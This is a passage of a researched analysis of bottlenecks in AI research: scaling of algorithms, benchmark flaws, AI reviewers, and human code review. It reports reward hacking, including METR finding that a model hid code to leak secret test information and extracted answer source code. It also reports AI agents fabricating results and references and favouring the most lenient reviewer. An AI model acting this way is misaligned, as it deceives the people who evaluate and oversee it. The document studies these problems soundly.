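The 1.9 is the loss that would remain after any amount of training. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improved faster as compute grew. Given these exponents, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows roughly as *C*^0.28, or by a factor of 1.9 for each tenfold increase in compute.

The measured gain was 7.9 times at an easy loss target and 29 times at a harder one. Extending the lines to 2017 compute levels gives a gain of about 77 times. By contrast, undoing four later changes to the Transformer hardly altered its exponent, which suggests that their value is about the same at any scale.

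Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the total gain since the LSTM to 3,360 times at 2023 compute levels. They attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations whose value depends on the amount of compute. The move to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data (Chinchilla scaling) contributed a further factor of 3.7. At the small compute levels of their experiments, the total gain might be only about 20 times.

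The extrapolation is fragile. The experiments ran for three days on eight processors, and the largest models were thousands of times smaller than leading ones. Even with the curve fixed to a measured value, a 25% smaller gap between the two exponents would lower the total from 3,360 to 485, and a 25% larger gap would raise it to 35,860. The two innovations would still account for most of the total in both cases.

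In a February 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI discussed an earlier version of the paper, which had larger totals. Epoch AI gave considerable weight to scale-dependence but called the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic. Better training data may explain much of the progress instead. Capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than methods that need scale do.

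Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that the paper may understate the effect. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a constant gain of 2 times to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. Two other papers disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with scale. One estimates it at 7 times with 10²² operations of training compute, and the other at 20 times with only 10²⁰.

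### How well small runs predict large ones

If the value of a change depends on scale, a small trial can mislead researchers even when they measure its result perfectly. The Transformer is a mild example, because a small trial would have undervalued it but still shown an unmistakable 7.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might hurt small models and help large ones, but they did not identify one in their experiments.

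Small runs more clearly misled researchers about how to split compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Later work traced their mistake partly to the small size of their models and partly to how they counted parameters and set up training. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling. According to Forethought, the two recipes are about equally good at 10²⁰ operations, but the newer one is at least ten times as efficient at the scale of leading models. Gundlach and colleagues find an advantage of less than tenfold over much of the range in use.

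Small runs can also make a change look better than it is. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, describing many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." He has worked with far larger models than those in the published experiments, but he gave no figure for how often this happens.

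Even at a fixed model size, testing changes one at a time may not show how much they help together. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the separate gains from the four later changes to the Transformer gives a factor of 3.55, but the changes together gave only 1.33, or 2.7 by another measure. Testing every combination of four changes takes 16 trials. Ten changes would take 1,024, which is feasible for tiny models but far too expensive for large ones.

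The public evidence is too thin to show how often a small trial gives the right result. It is consistent with small trials being adequate for most changes and least reliable for the few that matter most. Researchers can improve their chances by testing at several sizes and looking at the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend, but the compute required rises quickly with size, as it did in the *LinMix* project.

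As a rough illustration, suppose a leading company's main training run costs $100 million and a convincing trial needs a tenth of that compute. Testing a change means training one model with it and one without, which costs $20 million, so a research budget of $5 billion would cover at most 250 comparisons a year. Doubling the budget would allow 500, an elasticity of one. But if the company also doubled the size of its main run, and trials had to grow in proportion, it could still make only 250 comparisons.

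Larger trials are more realistic, and Forethought points out that they also make a method's gain easier to detect when that gain grows with scale. By the sample-size formula, confirming a gain that is twice as large on the test takes a quarter as many questions. In Forethought's example, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. A laboratory with more compute per trial may therefore need less skill to recognise a good idea.

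### Tests that take a fixed time

More processors let a laboratory run the parts of a test at the same time, but each part still takes as long as before. The table shows this for The Well and two tests of AI agents. Agents enter 75 data-science competitions in OpenAI's MLE-Bench and work on seven research engineering problems in METR's RE-Bench.

| Test | Separate runs | Time for each | Total time, one run after another | Total time, all runs at once |
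|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | 2.3 days | 8 hours |
| The Well | 80 | 12 hours | 40 days | 12 hours |
| MLE-Bench | 75 | 24 hours | 75 days | 24 hours |

MLE-Bench takes two and a half months on one machine and a day on 75. More machines don't shorten it further, but they can make the results more precise by running repetitions of the test in parallel. Eight repetitions of the whole test would need 600 machines and also take a day.

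Faster processors wouldn't shorten these tests either, because the time limit is part of the rules. RE-Bench gives agents and human experts the same number of hours so that their results are comparable. An agent on a faster processor would get more done in its eight hours, which would change what the score means.

UK AISI distinguishes between an agent using its compute serially during a test, on one long attempt at a task, and using it in parallel, on several attempts at once. Extra machines help only with parallel attempts. To find out whether an agent can work on a problem for three days, researchers generally have to let it work for three days.

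The same applies to changes whose value can be measured only in a large training run. Extra processors let a company try more of them at once, but it still has to wait for a full run to finish before learning whether any of them help.

The time that more machines can save in the 20-day research cycle depends on how much of the five days of evaluation is spent waiting. If results spent four days in a queue for machines and one day in a 24-hour test, enough new machines would cut the cycle to 16 days. They would save no time if the five days were a single uninterrupted test.

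## Evaluation that more compute does not buy by itself

With more compute, researchers can repeat a test to get a more precise score, but repetition doesn't improve the test's validity, which is how closely its score tracks the quality they care about. For example, a coding test might reject correct programs, or a reviewer might prefer a well-written paper to a sound one. Repeating a flawed test can make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

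### Choosing the best of many candidates

Much of AI research is a search in which a laboratory scores many candidate changes and keeps the best. A simple model shows how the result depends on the number of candidates and the validity of the score. Let quality and score both follow normal distributions with a correlation of *r*, and measure each in standard deviations above the average candidate. A candidate with a score of *z* then has an average quality of *r* × *z*. If the laboratory picks the highest score among *N* candidates, it can expect:

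quality of the winner = *r* × *m*(*N*)

Here *m*(*N*) is the average value of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates | *m*(*N*) | Quality of the winner, correlation 0.5 | Quality of the winner, correlation 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.08 |

Scoring 1,000 candidates instead of 100 improves the top-scoring one by 29%, an elasticity of about 0.11. Raising the correlation between scores and true quality from 0.5 to 0.8 improves it by 60%. To get the same gain from extra candidates alone, the laboratory would have to score about 19,000 instead of 100.

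Using more compute to repeat a test can average out random errors in its scores, but not consistent biases. If the correlation between scores and quality is 0.5, the variance of the errors is three times the variance of quality. If all of that error variance came from random variation between runs, averaging five or six runs of each test would raise the correlation to about 0.8. But if two thirds of it came from a consistent bias, such as higher scores for longer answers, even unlimited runs would raise the correlation only to about 0.58.

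The winner's score also exaggerates its quality. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 candidates appears to be 5 standard deviations of quality above average but is really 1.25 above. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 6.5 and 1.62. A lab that looked only at scores would overestimate the benefit of the extra candidates by a factor of four.

### When more search makes the result worse

In this model a larger search always helps at least a little, because normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. Some tests have errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. For example, one candidate in 1,000 might exploit a bug in the test and get the top score, although its quality is only average. If the other scores still have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the results are:

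| Candidates | Chance that an exploit wins | Quality of the winner without exploits | Quality of the winner with exploits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.93 | about 0 |

The best number of candidates is about 130. Beyond that, more compute makes the chosen candidate worse on average, and with 10,000 candidates it is no better on average than one picked at random.

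The same thing generally happens when errors are independent of quality and have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. If quality is normally distributed, the highest scores in a large enough search come almost entirely from errors. If quality also has a heavy tail, the outcome can be different, because a few candidates are good enough to stand out despite the errors. AI research may partly resemble this case, since Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains since 2017 to two innovations. A crude test could be enough to recognise the next Transformer but very misleading when used to choose among hundreds of small improvements.

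Economists call a similar problem Goodhart's law. In its common form, the law is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The best-known example in AI is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

Reward hacking can be worse than the table indicates, because the rate of exploits may rise above one in 1,000. An agent that tries thousands of ways to raise its score is in effect searching for bugs in the test. When it finds one, someone has to notice the exploit, decide that it doesn't count, and fix the test.

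### What it took to check two coding tests

Making a valid coding benchmark can take a lot of human work. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 programming problems, about 5,100 reviews in total, and kept 500 of the problems. Each remaining problem has automatic tests that check a model's program.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the benchmark's 500 problems were still flawed. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. About a third of the 138 had tests that required details missing from the problem description. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so it rejected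 correct programs that used another name.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

Some models had learned about the benchmark's tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes from its training data. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce solutions or problem descriptions from the benchmark. Repeating the test can't correct for this, because a model that has memorised an answer will usually give it again.

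OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

The errors could raise scores as well as lower them, because some tests were so lax that incomplete programs could pass. The best pass rate had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, the lowest count in the audit, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them. A gain of 2 percentage points on this benchmark is about 15 tasks, so an apparent improvement of that size could easily come from the broken ones.

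In both audits, OpenAI used compute for repeated runs and automatic filters, so that engineers did not have to review every problem. The two audits still took more than 2,200 individual reviews, and neither produced a repaired benchmark. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write and grade privately, though it acknowledges that these take a lot of resources.

Mathematics problems are also difficult to write correctly, even though they have definite answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) accompanied a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems.

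### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR's time horizon compares AI systems with people, so every task needs an estimate of how long a skilled person takes. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those, while the other 26 times were estimates.

METR also removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to exploit. With the new collection of tasks, the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of an older version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Random variation explains some of this, but METR considered the task changes a main cause.

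Measuring human performance on long tasks takes many hours of work because people have to do the tasks. One attempt at each of thirty month-long tasks, at 160 working hours per task, would take 4,800 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person. Each time AI systems double the length of task they can handle, the hours needed to measure human performance on the same number of tasks of the new length roughly double too.

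Running the test also takes much longer than the computing alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs for one model could in theory finish in about a day. In practice an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because METR has to restart failed runs, repair tasks and have several people check attempts that look like reward hacking. If computing takes one day of a seven-day evaluation and the other six days stay the same, infinitely fast processors would make the evaluation only 1.17 times faster.

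In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. In another it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

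| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. More runs of the same tasks might have narrowed the intervals, but they would not have settled the choice between 11 hours and 270 hours. That requires tasks the model can't cheat on, or people who can tell what the model would have achieved without cheating.

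A time horizon can also be misleading even when nobody cheats. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks which take 30. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that tests with automatic scoring favour tidy tasks and exaggerate what AI can do in real work. METR partly agrees. Its follow-up work found that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

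*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. If that result holds more widely, laboratories can't yet relieve the shortage of good tests by having AI write them.

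The best evidence that this shortage is not holding research back also comes from METR, whose *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

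Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so although the assessment counts against the idea that evaluation limits all AI research, it can't show whether evaluation limits the research that benchmarks measure badly.

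### Research papers by AI agents

Open-ended research has no automatic score, so people usually judge it by reading papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could produce good papers with little guidance. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each worked on 13 computer science topics three times, producing 117 papers in total. For each paper, the agent chose an idea, ran experiments, wrote a draft and revised it.

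Zhang and colleagues judged the papers in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic system, read only the manuscripts. Then the three agents reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs behind it. Finally, two of the study's authors inspected each paper together with its files.

From the manuscripts alone, the agents looked competitive. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 for an average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. When the reviewers could see the code and logs, the average score dropped by 0.85 for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex. Human inspection found more serious problems:

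| Problem | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 41% | 26% | 82% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. Fabrication didn't reliably raise scores, since Kimi Code had the most of it and scored lowest. But a reviewer who sees only the manuscript cannot directly tell an invented result from a real one.

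To test whether better hardware would help, Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat the eight topics that needed graphics processors, using H100s instead of the older A6000 and keeping the budget otherwise the same. The results did not improve consistently, and the average score in the reviews with code and logs fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that compute was not the bottleneck, but the rerun can't show that. It involved one agent and 24 new papers. If the scores vary as much as Codex's scores on manuscripts did, chance alone could explain the drop, and the data would also be consistent with a gain of about 0.2 points. The paper is also unclear about the hardware, listing one H100 in one place and eight in another. The rerun is still good evidence against a large improvement. A comparison with FARS, an automatic research system, supports the same conclusion.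 FARS reportedly spent about $1,000 per paper, compared with $9 in this study, and its papers scored lower than Claude Code's on the same manuscript review.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller study with much better judges. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers, so they couldn't find the answers online. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

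Both papers failed, with grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human researchers'. But they gave up on good ideas after small, unconvincing tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed.

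Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped them. But in a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left for testing the best one properly. More compute might have improved that paper, although the agent also made most of the same mistakes as the other agents.

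Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, a very small sample, because grading each one took experts days. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

### Replacing expert judgement with AI judges

AI systems can review research too. If their verdicts agreed closely enough with those of experts, a laboratory could buy more evaluation by buying more compute. The evidence so far suggests that AI reviewers are useful when they can check facts, but much less reliable at judging whether research is good.

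OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is among the more favourable cases. Investigator agents could read the code, run tests and look at failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision from their summaries. This process found 200 broken tasks and engineers found 249, and the two agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. The agents were more likely to overlook tests that let incomplete programs pass. Because both groups examined only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, the audit doesn't show how many of the other 445 were broken.

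The Stanford Agentic Reviewer was tested on a harder task. Zhang and colleagues used it to score 200 human-written papers, half of which ICLR had accepted. The accepted papers scored only 0.25 points higher on average than the rejected ones, compared with 1.52 points higher in the original human reviews. Given how widely the automatic scores varied, a 0.25-point gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 with ICLR's decisions.

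The comparison is unfair to the AI reviewer because the conference had used the human scores to decide which papers to accept. A second group of human reviewers would also have agreed less well with the first group. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, as Kirgis and colleagues recount. The AI reviewer's correlation with the papers' true quality could therefore be higher than 0.2, but nobody has measured it.

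In the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it flagged many of the faults the experts later criticised. But it listed these faults beside minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as equally important, adding caveats instead of changing the research. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones or rejects everything.

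In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work.

Even a weak judge can be valuable as a first filter. Zhang and colleagues read the Stanford system's reviews as favouring acceptance for 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. Suppose a reviewer with the same pass rates screened the invented laboratory's 100 weekly experiments, 6% of which contain a useful change. About 53 would pass, and 8.5% of those would be useful. The staff could evaluate 50 of them and find 4.3 useful changes a week, instead of 3 without the filter.

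The search model gives a similar result. In the next table, people can judge 50 candidates, and their verdicts correlate with quality at 0.8. The AI judge can score 1,000, and its errors are independent of the human errors.

| Method | Quality of the winner |
|---|---:|
| AI judge with correlation 0.5 chooses from 1,000 | 1.62 |
| People choose from 50 random candidates | 1.80 |
| AI judge with correlation 0.2 selects 50 of 1,000, people choose from those | 2.17 |
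| AI judge with correlation 0.5 selects 50 of 1,000, people choose from those | 2.55 |
| People choose from all 1,000 | 2.59 |

An AI judge choosing alone from 1,000 candidates does worse than people choosing from 50. But if it filters the 1,000 and people choose from those that remain, the laboratory gets almost all the benefit of having people judge every candidate. So compute can replace a lot of expert work in this model, provided that experts still make the final choice.

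The experts also protect the laboratory against exploits. If one candidate in 1,000 fools the AI judge completely, a pool of 1,000 contains about one exploit, which takes up one of the 50 places until the experts reject it. With 50,000 candidates, about 50 exploits would fill nearly all 50 places, and the experts would have almost nothing good to choose from.

The assumption of independent errors is important and probably too optimistic. If the AI judge and the experts are both impressed by polished writing, both may accept a polished but worthless paper. Adding more AI judges may not help much, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. With more judges, agents can also give more weight to the one they like. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had access to several AI reviewers and gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

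A laboratory can find out how good its AI judge is only by comparing it with experts. Zhang and colleagues could use 200 papers that people had already reviewed. If a laboratory needed new verdicts on 200 pieces of research and each took an expert two days, the comparison would require 400 days of expert work. The laboratory would have to repeat at least part of this whenever its agents started producing a different kind of research or learned what the judge scores highly.

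## Human decisions, code review and integration

Code review, integration and the choice of what to try next still depend largely on people, and AI agents have greatly increased the amount of work that reaches these stages.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The number of lines of code Anthropic's engineers merged each day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March 2026 it surveyed 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

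Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Such fixes speed up research only if the errors were slowing it down.

The increase also gives reviewers more code to read. If an engineer spent an hour a day on review in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take the whole working day. Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck but doesn't report how many changes are waiting for review or how long they wait.

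An automated reviewer based on Claude now reads proposed code changes before they can merge. When Anthropic tried it on old code, it found about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool can catch some that human review doesn't. But Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the tool raised, which people would have to check.

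Catching a third of the bugs may not be enough to make up for the extra code. If bugs grew in proportion to code, an eightfold increase in code would leave more than five times as many bugs, even after the tool removed a third. Fewer bugs would remain if AI wrote cleaner code than people do, but many of Anthropic's staff think the two are now about equal.

Anthropic also has far more new ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. It doesn't say whether it is short of people to choose among them or compute to test them. More processors would help directly only with a compute shortage.

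### Review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed outside evidence comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared codebase. The company did not limit how much its engineers could use AI coding tools.

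*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but other changes at the company may explain part of this. The paper therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using other developers in the same month as a control. Its main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

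The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods give average effects of adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Review changed more than the output figures suggest:

| Measure | Before | End of the study |
|---|---:|---:|
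| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Given the shares in the table, the number of pull requests with written human comments grew about 1.7 times, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. People approved more changes without comment and left more of the reviewing to AI, but the amount of careful reviewing per person barely rose.

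Careful human review also became slower. Before the increase, 90% of the merged pull requests that received it were finished within about 63 hours of the first work on them. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped careful review.

This is good evidence that careful review was a bottleneck, but the bottleneck didn't cap the company's output. Merged pull requests rose about 2.9 times, nearly twice as much as the number of reviewers did. The bottleneck was what Goldratt calls a policy constraint, and the company relaxed the policy.

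Whether this was a good decision depends on what the missing reviews would have found. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review had found nothing important and had limited the company unnecessarily. But these measures can't detect slow damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, and He and colleagues don't rule it out.

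They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number of unmerged ones grew about fivefold. Reviewers may have rejected more bad changes, or developers may have abandoned more attempts because each one took less effort.

In the study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. The elasticity of pull requests with respect to spending was therefore about 0.18. This is a rough indication of what extra compute bought, not a causal estimate, because the models improved over the same months and some of the spending replaced spending on another tool, Cursor.

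### Code that merges without review

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, pull requests from AI agents merged faster on average than those from people. But at the company studied by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

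Part of the difference may come from developers giving agents simpler and better-defined tasks, which a comparison of plain averages doesn't correct for. Fast merging also doesn't prove that reviewers have time to spare. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code in the public repositories of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate hardly changed over the study period. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

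Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before people used AI agents, so agents can explain only the later fall. Public repositories also leave out most of the code leading companies use to build their models, and those companies may review that code more strictly.

### From written code to released software

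A merged change may still be far from a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI remains at release, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier. This reduced the risk that the comparison group was using AI privately.

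The table shows the effects of three generations of tools 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a recorded set of code changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents supervised by a developer | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
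| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not reported | +30% |

The totals add up effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated on different groups of developers, so they don't measure how the same people changed after adopting all three kinds of tool. The contrast between lines of code and releases still supports Anthropic's warning about measuring productivity in lines.

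Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort through a CES function. The best fit to the data has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and an output elasticity of 0.75 for work from the previous stage.

With these values, the 228% increase in lines of code from autocomplete gives a predicted 9% increase in releases, close to the observed 10%. Even unlimited code would raise the prediction only to about 9.5% if human effort at the later stages stayed the same, so almost any further gain would have to come from helping with those stages. This fits the larger effect of agents, which can also edit many files and prepare changes for review.

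The elasticity of 0.25 is less certain than its close fit suggests. Demirer and colleagues estimated it only from autocomplete, because agents affect several stages at once. They chose two parameters to match five numbers and assumed that every stage had the same parameters. They describe the exercise as suggestive.

There are other explanations for the small rise in releases:

- **Longer code:** AI tools often write more lines than necessary. Demirer and colleagues accept that this could inflate the counts of lines and files, but it can't explain why the gain also shrinks between commits and releases.
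- **Delay:** finishing a release takes time, and the effect on releases built up gradually. A study that followed developers for longer might find a larger one.
- **Larger releases:** a project that publishes a new version every month could put twice as much into each version without any increase in the count.
- **Differences between tools and users:** releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted the agents from GitHub Copilot or OpenAI Codex. The people who chose each tool may have been different to begin with.

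Human bottlenecks probably explain part of the gap, because the gains shrink over several stages and not only in the number of releases. But the 30% estimate covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted AI, and most developers rarely publish one, so it does not measure how much a laboratory's research would speed up.

The paper also found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The apps may have been poor, or people may have had no time to find and try them. Users' limited attention matters less inside a laboratory, which can use its own improvements directly, but its staff still have to notice which ones are worth using.

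### How much steering agents need

People spend time directing agents during the work as well as reviewing it afterwards. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents' total running time had been less than its staff's working time.

The 3.1 figure measures the agents' running time, not their output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it into 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, spread over agents that may run at the same time. An hour an agent spends repeating a mistake counts as much as an hour spent solving a problem.

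OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear and don't show how much time people spent on tasks that failed.

Whether people are the bottleneck depends on how long each intervention takes as well as how often they intervene. One person could steer 32 tasks in an eight-hour day if each needed 15 minutes of human attention, but only four if each needed two hours. OpenAI reports how often people stepped in but not for how long.

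Agents have also reduced some of the time researchers spend waiting for other people. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments didn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell. Here, compute spent on agents replaced human help and let the teams do other work.

High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text OpenAI's agents produced, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. But the share of text is weak evidence about the agents' influence, because a plan that decides a month of research may be a page long, while the code for it runs to thousands of lines.

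### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested more directly whether AI could take over some of these decisions. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At 129 moments in these sessions, the researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. Anthropic showed several models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

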